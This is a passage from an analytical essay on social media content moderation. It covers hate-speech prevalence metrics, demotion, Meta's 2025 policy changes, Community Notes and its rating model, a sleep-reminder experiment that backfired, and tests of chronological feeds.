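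Rosen replied that the right measure was prevalence, the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking posts, not the number of removals. For hate speech, prevalence was about 0.05%, or 5 views in every 10,000, and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters.

If 500 out of a million views are of hate speech, prevalence is 0.05%, regardless of how many of those 500 views went to posts that Facebook removes. If the removed posts received 4% of them, that is 20 views, and the other 480 went to posts that stayed up. Facebook could also halve prevalence without removing any more posts, by demoting likely hate speech so that half as many people saw it. Rosen's defence rests partly on this, since a count of removals doesn't include demotions.

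Facebook also published a third figure, the proactive rate, which is the share of removed hate speech that the company found before a user reported it. By then the rate was over 97%, up from 23.6% when Facebook began reporting it. A company that removes 4 of every 100 hateful posts can still have a proactive rate of 97%, and Rosen acknowledged that the rate doesn't measure what Facebook misses. According to the documents that Fox Business describes, Facebook had also cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. With fewer complaints, software will find a larger share of the posts removed, even if it gets no better at finding them.

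Prevalence is the better guide to how much hate speech an average user sees. But if 1% of users received all the hate speech on Facebook, it would make up 5% of what they saw, and the average would still be 0.05%. There may also be large differences between countries that the average doesn't show. According to a 2021 document described in a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald, Facebook had very few moderators for the Arabic dialects of Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Libya. In Afghanistan, even the pages explaining how to report hate speech were badly translated.

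The removal estimates are shares of views, and a post that Facebook deletes before anyone opens it has no views. The estimates therefore understate the benefit of fast removal unless the employees adjusted for the views such posts would have had. They do show how seldom a person who posts hate speech will have it taken down, which prevalence can't show. Facebook doesn't punish an account for a post that it only demotes.

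### Zuckerberg's argument about borderline posts

Removing posts would fall short even with a perfect classifier, for a reason Zuckerberg described in a 2018 note. Facebook's research suggested that the closer a post gets to breaking the rules, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. He thought this happened wherever the company drew the line.

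Suppose Facebook scored posts for provocation from 0 to 100 and banned everything above 80. If engagement rises with provocation, the allowed posts with the most engagement would score in the high 70s. Banning everything above 60 would lower that to the high 50s. Facebook would remove more posts, but people running pages would still reach the largest audience by posting as close to the limit as they dared.

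His remedy was to reduce a post's distribution more the closer it came to the line. This changes the incentive only if the reduction is large enough that borderline posts do worse than mild ones. Suppose a mild post gets 100 comments and a borderline one gets 200. If Facebook cuts the borderline post's reach by 40%, it still gets about 120 comments, and its author still has a reason to provoke. A 60% cut brings it down to about 80, fewer than the mild post gets.

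This is still demotion, but it is meant to change what people write. Zuckerberg wanted to extend it beyond the feed to recommended groups and pages.

Outsiders couldn't check the research Zuckerberg cited, but other evidence points the same way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2019 Facebook analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring. Many of the platform staff at their workshop had also found such a relationship, though not everywhere. The relationship was stronger for political and health posts, so his claim that it applies to almost every category may be too broad.

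Under *Types of Content We Demote*, as updated in July 2025, Meta now makes borderline posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. This respects users' choices, but it probably weakens the incentive Zuckerberg described, because a page whose followers enjoy provocative posts loses less reach by publishing them.

### Half of a billion is still a large score

Some of Facebook's demotions were far too weak. The Washington Post reports that the average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, and that Facebook's software could halve the score of a post it classified as bad. This was enough to push most posts well down the feed. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts could reach a billion, so halving their scores still left them far above the average post.

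Halving a score of one billion leaves 500 million, still more than a million times an ordinary post's score of 300. Facebook would have had to halve the original score 22 times to bring it below 300. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

A plain weighted sum of probabilities can't produce scores that high. No probability is larger than 1, so the sum can't exceed the total of the weights, and the largest single weight in the leaked papers is 600. Something else must have raised the scores, perhaps extra multipliers or the downstream MSI term, which counts future comments and reshares and so has no fixed upper limit.

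Only a few posts had such scores, so most demotions may have worked as intended. But demotion failed on the posts that Facebook's formula scored highest, which were presumably among those most likely to spread. A limit on scores would fix this. With a maximum of 500, for example, a halved post could score no more than 250. The limit would also apply to harmless posts, so making demotion work required changing the scoring formula.

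### Two tests of what demotion costs

Facebook tested how its quality terms and demotions affected user activity by switching many of them off for a random group of users, which it called the minimal integrity holdout. Cunningham and colleagues report that after a month this group was more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more items, but after two years it was less active.

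A typical launch test, lasting a week or two, would therefore have counted against these terms, even though they helped keep people on Facebook over two years. A likely explanation is that people click on rubbish for a while and then gradually tire of a feed full of it. The terms that mattered most dealt with clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to display advertising. Few people would miss either, so the result may not apply to partisan insults, which have a loyal audience. The holdout also had a downside for the people in it. The Washington Post describes an experiment of this kind in which users without the usual safety measures saw more misinformation and "sexual/shocking" content.

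Facebook also tested a stronger demotion. It asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with high reach were more likely to be rated bad. It then trained a model to predict these answers and demoted posts that users would probably call "bad for the world". *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, a discussion forum post by skybrian, quotes a November 2020 New York Times article on the results. According to the article, users saw a smaller amount of objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions".

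The team tried again, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, while sessions and time spent held steady, and Facebook approved it.

The fall in sessions doesn't establish that the company chose growth over a better feed. Skybrian, who shared the article roughly because it seemed to show that, added that Facebook ought to find out why sessions fell before acting, as there could be good or bad reasons. An early fall also isn't proof of a lasting one, since activity in the holdout went one way after a month and the other after two years. To find out whether the fall would last, Facebook would have had to keep the stronger version running on some users for much longer.

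### The emergency measures of 2020 and 2021

Before the US election of November 2020, Facebook prepared temporary measures that staff called "break the glass", some of which changed the ranking formula (NPR, 2021). Several days after the vote, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score for each publisher based on signals about the quality of its journalism. Employees asked whether this "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said the changes were always meant to be temporary.

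Facebook rolled back as many as 22 of the measures at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet that The Philadelphia Inquirer describes. Fortune (2021), also citing leaked documents, reports that the company had dismantled many of its election safeguards by mid-December but kept some, such as its election war room, until after the inauguration.

On 6 January 2021, while a crowd stormed the Capitol, users reported posts for inciting violence at around seven times the hourly rate of the week before, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response*. Facebook restored emergency measures, including the cap on live video's weight described earlier. An internal assessment found that waiting for the policy team's approval had delayed their return.

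Facebook defends itself in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021), writing that it kept many of the measures until more than a month after major news outlets had called the result and signs of threats had levelled off. The company says it is "absurd" to blame the riot on how it handled one item in a long list of precautions, and holds those who broke the law and those who incited them responsible. The two accounts of the timing are consistent, since news outlets called the election on 7 November and a month later is early December, but they differ over whether a month was long enough.

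Nobody can say whether keeping the measures would have made a difference on 6 January. Facebook changed many things at once in response to events, and the public has seen no comparison with users who kept the measures. A leaked memo for the congressional committee that investigated the riot gives dates for twelve of them, but the public still knows very little about them, according to a writer for Tech Policy Press (2024) who helped draft the memo.

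In October 2020 Facebook announced that it would stop recommending groups that discuss social and political issues. Because of technical problems, 3 million US users a day still got recommendations for at least one of the 700,000 groups it had identified until mid-January 2021, according to a research note described in the NZ Herald.

### Harms that a ranking change can't handle

The case for removing posts is strongest when even one view is too many. A new ranking weight that cut the reach of bad posts by 30% would be a great success against clickbait, but it would be inadequate for images of child abuse. Posts containing such images are also rare and may not attract unusual engagement, so a general ranking rule could hardly single them out.

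Facebook also can't report crimes by changing how it ranks posts. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Detection can be useful even when the goal isn't to remove the post. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that software looking for signs of suicide risk had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people within a year.

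Software detects some of these harms better than others. At the time of his note, of the content that Facebook removed, software had found 99% of the terrorist content, 96% of the nudity, and only 52% of the hate speech before any user reported it. These rates cover only what Facebook removed, so they don't measure how much it missed. But the order is plausible, because software can often recognize nudity more easily than it can tell whether someone is using a slur or condemning it.

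In 2018, Facebook acknowledged that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar, where hatred against the Rohingya minority had spread (Fortune, 2025). By the third quarter of that year, it was finding about 63% of the hate speech it removed there before users reported it, up from 13% at the end of 2017. A large part of the remedy was hiring people who could read the posts, and Facebook planned to have at least 100 Burmese language experts by the end of 2018.

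### The retreat of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg said that moderation on Facebook and Instagram had involved "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Hendrix (2025) published the transcript in *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Meta would replace US fact-checkers with notes written by users and drop some rules on topics such as immigration and gender. Its filters would scan only for illegal and severe violations, and Meta would act on milder ones only after a user reported them. Meta would also require much higher confidence before its software removed a post.

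Zuckerberg said the last change "means we're going to catch less bad stuff," but that Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts by mistake.

Critics of over-removal had good reason to welcome some of these changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta recognized the mistakes its automated flagging had caused. But EFF (2025) also pointed to reports that the company had been heavily censoring LGBTQ+ content, and hoped the lighter rules would extend beyond controversial political topics. A Meta executive later argued that the old system had restricted some Jewish communities from speaking out against antisemitism. In both cases moderation may have silenced people it was supposed to protect, which Rosen had warned a low threshold would do.

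Critics objected mainly to how Meta would handle milder violations. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who had worked on harassment, was more worried about this change than about fact-checking, because Meta would now wait for reports of self-harm content, bullying and harassment before acting. A teenager being bullied may not report it, and members of a group that enjoys hateful posts have little reason to report one another. Critics were also suspicious of the timing. On the day of the announcement, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that a new president who believed in free expression "makes a difference".

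### Enforcement figures since then

Meta removed about 5.8 million hate speech items from Facebook in the last quarter of 2024, but only 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission*, an account of hearings in Australia. Benjamin Good, the Meta executive who gave evidence there, accepted that removals had fallen by about 79%, but said he didn't know whether the switch to user reports explained all of it. The narrower rules could account for some of the drop, since Meta doesn't count a post as hate speech if it no longer breaks a rule.

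Meta also claims, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), to have cut US enforcement mistakes by more than 75% since the effort began. Later that year it started publishing its precision, the share of removals that are correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and estimates that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. People post hundreds of billions of times a quarter, so that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. By mid-2026 precision on Facebook was around 91%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

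Precision doesn't measure missed posts. In the invented example, 90.5% of the posts removed at the 0.80 threshold are hateful, but 638 of the 1,000 hateful posts stay up.

Meta uses prevalence to measure the posts it misses, and says it has stayed steady for most kinds of violation. The exceptions included violent content and harassment. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* describes increases in both in the first report after the announcement. Violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20% of Facebook views in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth, but had risen to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the last rise to real-world events.

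These figures are hard to compare. Meta estimates prevalence by having people label samples of posts, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes an earlier rise in the measured prevalence of violent content to better training of the labellers. Meta gave a similar explanation for several increases in late 2025, and has since begun using AI to help measure prevalence. Its rules have also changed. If Meta stops banning an insult, people can see it more often while the measured prevalence of hate speech stays flat or falls.

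Outside groups have reported much larger changes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, analyzed nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the new policies. Violent threats quadrupled and harassment more than doubled, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) attributes the increase to the new policies. That may be right, but a new presidency also began in the period after the change, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. Comments to members of Congress may also be unusually hostile, so the increase may not apply to Facebook as a whole.

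In a smaller test of how well user reports work, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and 8 of the posts, and in 20 cases replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The League chose the items by its own judgment, so some may have been within Meta's rules.

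A more accurate classifier can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* claims that new systems found more than twice as much rule-breaking sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits large language models with lowering the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026. These are the company's own results, and they cover only sexual content, which its software already handled better than hate speech in 2018.

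## Labels, community notes and reminders

The user-written notes that replaced Meta's US fact-checkers leave a false post up and add information to it. Warning labels do the same, and reminders to stop scrolling take a similar approach to habitual use. None of these measures removes or demotes posts or changes any weight in the ranking objective, so they can work only by changing what people do after reading them.

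### Belief, sharing and the posts without a label

A fact-check label tells readers that a checker has rated a post false. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier lab and survey experiments in which labels helped people tell true content from false and made them less willing to share the false content. It also cites surveys in which 70% of Republicans and half of all US adults believed fact-checkers are biased. A flag that gives no reason depends heavily on trust in the checker. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people, whatever their politics, put more trust in notes that explained the error than in bare flags.

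Twitter tested labels with explanations on its own users during the pilot of Birdwatch, which later became Community Notes. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, all Twitter employees, showed people real tweets that contributors had annotated, and showed a random subset of those people the note as well. They then asked whether people agreed with a summary of the tweet's main claim. In the April 2022 round, which used 46 notes, people who saw the note were about 26% less likely to agree. If 40% of readers would have agreed without the note, about 30% would agree after seeing it. The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers describe it as comparable in size to the effect of journalists' fact-checks.

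However, the note had no significant effect when the researchers asked a different question, whether the tweet was accurate. They speculate that some readers accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. If so, a label may correct a false claim without changing the opinion that the claim supported.

In a randomized test during normal use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated tweets. This is better evidence about sharing than people's stated intentions.

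Labels may also make unlabeled posts more believable, because people who know that a platform labels falsehoods may take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. How much it matters depends on the share of false posts that are labeled. Suppose 100 false posts have equal audiences, who are equally inclined to believe them, and 10 of the posts carry a label that cuts belief by 26%. A 2.9% rise in belief in the other 90 would cancel the benefit. If only 3 posts had a label, a 0.8% rise in the other 97 would be enough. None of the studies covered here measured this effect for notes on X, and Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, say they can't test for it with their data.

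### How Community Notes selects a note

On X, enrolled contributors write notes and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. Other users see a note only if its score is high enough. Twitter's earliest rule required 84% of ratings to be helpful, which would let a large group with one point of view publish notes by itself. Wojcik and colleagues replaced this rule with a model that predicts each rating:

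predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the software infers from patterns in the ratings, without asking about anyone's politics. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's general helpfulness, the part of its ratings that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains. Only i_n determines whether the note appears, and in 2022 it had to reach 0.40.

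Suppose two notes compete on a post about a city budget. Raters on the left have a viewpoint of +1 and raters on the right have −1. μ is 0.30, and i_u is zero because all raters are equally lenient.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | All helpful ratings | Viewpoint (f_n) | General helpfulness (i_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 36 of 40 | 1 of 4 | 37 of 44 (84%) | 0.325 | 0.275 |
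| Note B | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 16 (75%) | 0 | 0.45 |

For note A, the model has to match an average rating of 0.90 on the left and 0.25 on the right, so 0.30 + i_n + f_n = 0.90 and 0.30 + i_n − f_n = 0.25, which gives an i_n of 0.275. For note B, both averages are 0.75, so the viewpoint term is zero and i_n is 0.45. X would show note B but not note A, although note A has three times as many supporters and would have passed the old 84% rule. Having 40 raters on the left doesn't help note A, because the model also has to fit the mostly low ratings from the four on the right.

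If nobody on the right had rated note A, we couldn't tell from its ratings whether it was a good note or just one that the left agreed with. The real model handles this by penalizing large values, and in 2022 it penalized i_n five times as heavily as f_n. Note A's average on the left is 0.60 above the baseline, so the model would attribute about 0.50 of that to viewpoint and 0.10 to general helpfulness. With raters on both sides, as in the table, the penalties would lower each note's score by less than 0.01.

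In a December 2021 survey, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. Twitter used that survey to pick the method, so the advantage may be partly luck. The 26% from the later survey is a safer estimate, though that survey included notes with scores too low for Twitter to publish. The official code still calculated i_n in May 2026, when *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran the code on the full history of notes.

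The model finds whichever division best explains the ratings, which may not be political. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that in some countries contributors might divide over something like a popular soccer player. A note supported by both camps would then have passed a test that has little to do with politics. The selection rule is a form of bridging-based ranking, but it applies only to notes and doesn't change how posts in the feed are ranked.

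### Most reposts happen before the note

X doesn't automatically show a post to fewer people when it gets a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). Any fall in the post's spread therefore has to start with readers who decide not to share it.

Slaughter and colleagues tracked 40,078 posts for which contributors proposed notes between March and June 2023. For each of the 6,757 posts that got a published note, they built a comparison from posts whose proposed notes never appeared, weighted to match its earlier views, likes, replies and reposts. They then compared the posts over the next 48 hours.

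| Measure | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The two columns together imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the notes arrived. If cutting later reposts by 46.1% reduces the total by 11.6%, later reposts would have made up about a quarter of the total (0.116 / 0.461 ≈ 0.25).

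Faster notes were associated with much larger reductions. Posts that got a note within 12 hours lost 24.9% of their total reposts, while those that got one after more than 47 hours lost 0.1%. After these late notes, views and replies grew faster than in the comparison, by 13.6% and 27.0%, perhaps because the notes drew attention to old posts. Posts that get quick notes may differ in other ways, so speed may not be the only reason for the larger reductions.

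Notes also shortened resharing chains by more than the fall in reposts would explain. This is consistent with notes having more influence on people who see a post far along the chain than on the author's own followers, who may already share the author's views. Facebook's limits on deep reshares also targeted the far end of these chains, but they applied whether or not anyone had checked the post.

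Chuai and colleagues found a larger effect over a longer period, from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts that had notes with similar posts that didn't, and estimated that notes cut subsequent reposts by 62.0%. The reduction grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth. Users also deleted 17.3% of the posts with notes, compared with 9.8% of those without. But posts that eventually got notes typically received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, and the median note didn't appear until 18.1 hours after the post.

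Neither study randomized which posts got a note. A post that gets one may be more plainly false than a post whose proposed notes fail, and it might have lost support anyway. This is less of a worry because both teams ran placebo tests and found no effect where there shouldn't have been one. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites a later analysis by some of the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since a note that appears after most of the reposting can sharply reduce later reposts but barely change the total.

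Notes can also provoke engagement. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* cites evidence that they lead people to post angrier and more disgusted replies to misleading posts. A ranking formula that rewards replies would count these too, unless it accounted for their tone. On average, this effect probably doesn't outweigh the benefit of notes, because total replies fell in the study by Slaughter and colleagues.

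### Notes that nobody sees

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes and found that X had displayed 10.0% of them. Of those, 30.2% later disappeared, so about 7% of all the notes stayed up. A note may disappear because later raters found an error that the first ones missed. But readers who saw the post while the note was up won't know that it has gone.

The 10% isn't the share of false posts that get a note, because some unpublished notes are wrong or unhelpful and several notes may be proposed for the same post. In Slaughter and colleagues' sample, 16.9% of posts with a proposed note got a published one. They couldn't tell from their data how many misleading posts never had a note proposed, which is the number needed to judge the whole system.

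Notes in smaller languages are less likely to reach helpful status. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that an average of 10.9% of notes reached that status in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but only 5.83% did in Polish. Among the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no helpful notes. Facebook's classifiers also tended to be weak outside English, so replacing software with volunteers doesn't remove that weakness.

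Growth has also strained the system. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes X publishes had been broadly falling since May 2024, and warns that contributors may give up if most of their notes are not published. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) found that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. X now lets AI systems submit notes, which makes notes easier to produce, but people still have to rate them.

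AI could still reduce the delay. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 15.3 hours for a post's first helpful note, but a median of only 6.2 hours between a note being written and being rated helpful. Much of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone has written the note. Platforms can also save time by reusing notes, as X already does for posts that contain the same image or video. Arora and colleagues tried this with text, using notes from X for posts on the social network Bluesky. Of 340 claims that had notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and 48% of the matching posts were published when a helpful note already existed. Their automated system was right in 72.6% of the matches they checked, so more than a quarter of its notes would have been attached to posts they didn't fit.

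Meta gives much less data about its version. In September 2026 it announced that the US program had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million Americans had seen a note in July (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Mündges points out that this is only 0.036 published notes per contributor. A few notes on very popular posts could produce the audience figure even if most false posts had none.

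Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, which suggests that coverage is thin. The comparison depends on that site's choice of posts, and contributors may have caught falsehoods outside that selection. The US midterms of November 2026 were the first nationwide vote since Meta ended US fact-checking. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that notes caught politicians, but contributors behaved differently from professional fact-checkers.

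Jahangir reports that Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's policies, had already raised concerns about the delays and the low number of notes in March 2026. Meta told the Board that a note doesn't reduce a post's distribution or advertising income, or give its author a strike. A note therefore hurts a page that posts a popular hoax only if readers decide not to like or share the post.

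### A reminder to sleep that kept people watching

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users, ran in 2022 to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers and a pianist, recorded friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Most of the videos were less than 30 seconds long.

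From 29 April to 6 May, the platform boosted these videos for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed amount to the ranking score of every sleep reminder. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others.

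About 18.5% of the users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. During the campaign, the boosted group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. These averages include the majority who never received a reminder. Among people who received one because of the boost, the researchers estimate that night use rose by 92.85%. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip, and they acknowledge that their results appear unusually large compared with those of other platform experiments.

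Several checks support the finding that the boost caused the rise. The two groups had almost the same usage in the week before the campaign. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect, and neither did live-stream viewing, which the boost didn't cover.

The increase also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

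### What the recommender learned

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender data on tastes it had underestimated. Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance that Mei will watch a celebrity clip to the end. Celebrity clips then rank too low to reach her feed, so the software gets no data that could correct the estimate. The boost puts a reminder in her feed at 2 a.m., she watches all of it, and the software raises its estimate to 15%. The next week, other celebrity videos rank high enough to appear, and she stays up to watch them.

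The campaign changed the p's in the ranking formula but not the w's, the weights that the platform sets to serve its business goals. As the researchers describe it, the formula gives no credit when a viewer closes the app and goes to sleep. Mei's response to the reminder therefore became training data for an objective that still rewarded keeping her watching.

The later feeds fit this explanation. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9% relative to the comparison group, and anime rose by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4%. The kinds of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. People also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, but these increases didn't follow the same pattern. If the clips had simply advertised celebrity content, viewing rates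 would probably have risen most in the categories closest to it. The researchers instead suggest that the software got better at choosing videos within each category.

The evidence is weaker for this mechanism than for the rise in use, because nobody observed the recommender's estimates changing. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the later weeks, much less than the share of games did. The software takes the time of day into account, so some of the shift could reflect people watching more at 3 a.m., when it may recommend different things. The researchers also expected the largest effects on users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimated effects followed that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

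A lasting habit of staying up late might also explain the effect. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of videos. Live-stream viewing also did not rise, which counts against a general habit, since people who were awake anyway could have watched streams too. The recommender probably learned to some extent, but this may not explain the whole effect. The comparison could even understate the effect, because the two groups shared parts of the same recommender and the boosted group's behaviour may have changed what the other group saw.

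The reminders in this experiment were entertaining videos of famous people, shown in the feed they were meant to get people to leave, so the result doesn't show that every reminder backfires. A plain on-screen message, like ChatGPT's break reminders, wouldn't give a video recommender a celebrity clip to learn from. The platform tested neither such a message nor the same advice from an unknown speaker, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being told to sleep from the effect of seeing a celebrity. It also measured time on the app, not sleep, so it can't show how much sleep people lost.

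## Chronological feeds

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, so predicted clicks, comments and viewing time no longer affect the order. This removes the reward for keeping users up, which the short-video platform kept in its ranking formula even while urging them to go to bed. In the invented example of the dog photo and the post insulting the mayor, the later post would appear higher.

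A chronological feed sets every engagement weight in the scoring formula to zero. The platform can still delete posts, but demotions no longer have any effect, and neither do quality terms unless the platform keeps them as separate filters. Four tests on real users suggest what happens when a platform makes all these changes at once.

| Platform | Who took part | When and for how long | What happened on the chronological feed |
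|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.05% of users | February 2018, probably at least 10 days | Less engagement, 50% more posts hidden, more ads seen |
| Twitter | A holdout group | From 2016, for years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day, with a rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8% higher |
| Facebook and Instagram | About 23,000 and 21,000 US users | September to December 2020 | Less time spent, more untrustworthy content, no measurable change in political attitudes |
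| X | 4,965 US users | Seven weeks in summer 2023 | No measurable change in opinions, although switching to the ranked feed did change some |

### Tests inside Facebook and Twitter

In February 2018, a month after Facebook announced its switch to meaningful social interactions, one of its researchers almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported the leaked results, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes them at length. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more content from groups and twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on them. The researcher noted that Facebook normally cut the distribution of such posts "massively" because they drew constant complaints about quality.

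That remark may explain some of the hiding. People were probably annoyed by posts that Facebook had been holding back, as well as by the loss of posts chosen for them.

People also spent longer scrolling to find something interesting and saw more advertisements, so Facebook earned more from them. Techdirt takes this as evidence that the company does not always put revenue first, since it kept the ranked feed. But Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 Facebook test, probably the same one, in which time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Both accounts could be right if people scrolled further through the feed but spent less time on Facebook overall. In that case the extra revenue might not have lasted, and Techdirt accepts that annoyed users might eventually leave.

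Twitter's evidence covers a much longer period. The company began ranking its feed in 2016 and kept a holdout group on the chronological version. Cunningham and colleagues report that this group saw about 38% fewer posts per day, but that the rate of posts Twitter classed as "marginally abusive" was about 8% higher. Their source, *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023), adds that people with ranked feeds still saw more such posts in total because they saw more posts overall.

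Suppose someone with a ranked feed sees 1,000 posts a day, 10 of them marginally abusive. On the chronological feed, the same person would see 620 posts, about 6.7 of them marginally abusive. The share of abusive posts is slightly higher on the chronological feed, but the daily total is about a third lower. If each abusive post does its own harm, the daily total is the better measure. The share is more useful for judging how well a feed selects posts, since any feed that drives people away will reduce the total.

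### Three months around the 2020 election

The largest published test of chronological feeds ran on Facebook and Instagram from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) describe moving a random sample of consenting US users to chronological feeds and leaving others on the default. The study included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

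According to the research team's own account in the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta agreed that it could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and that the outside academics leading the study would have the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence (quoted in Prithvi Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023).

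Participants on the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the US, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. That is a fall of about 21% (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79), close to the 20% that Cunningham and colleagues report for Facebook. They report 10% for Instagram. Some of the time went to competitors, and Iyer reports increases of 36% on TikTok and 20% on YouTube. If only one company dropped ranking, it would therefore lose users to apps that kept it, but an industry-wide rule might prevent this.

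The research team gives these figures for what people saw:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change on chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change on chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
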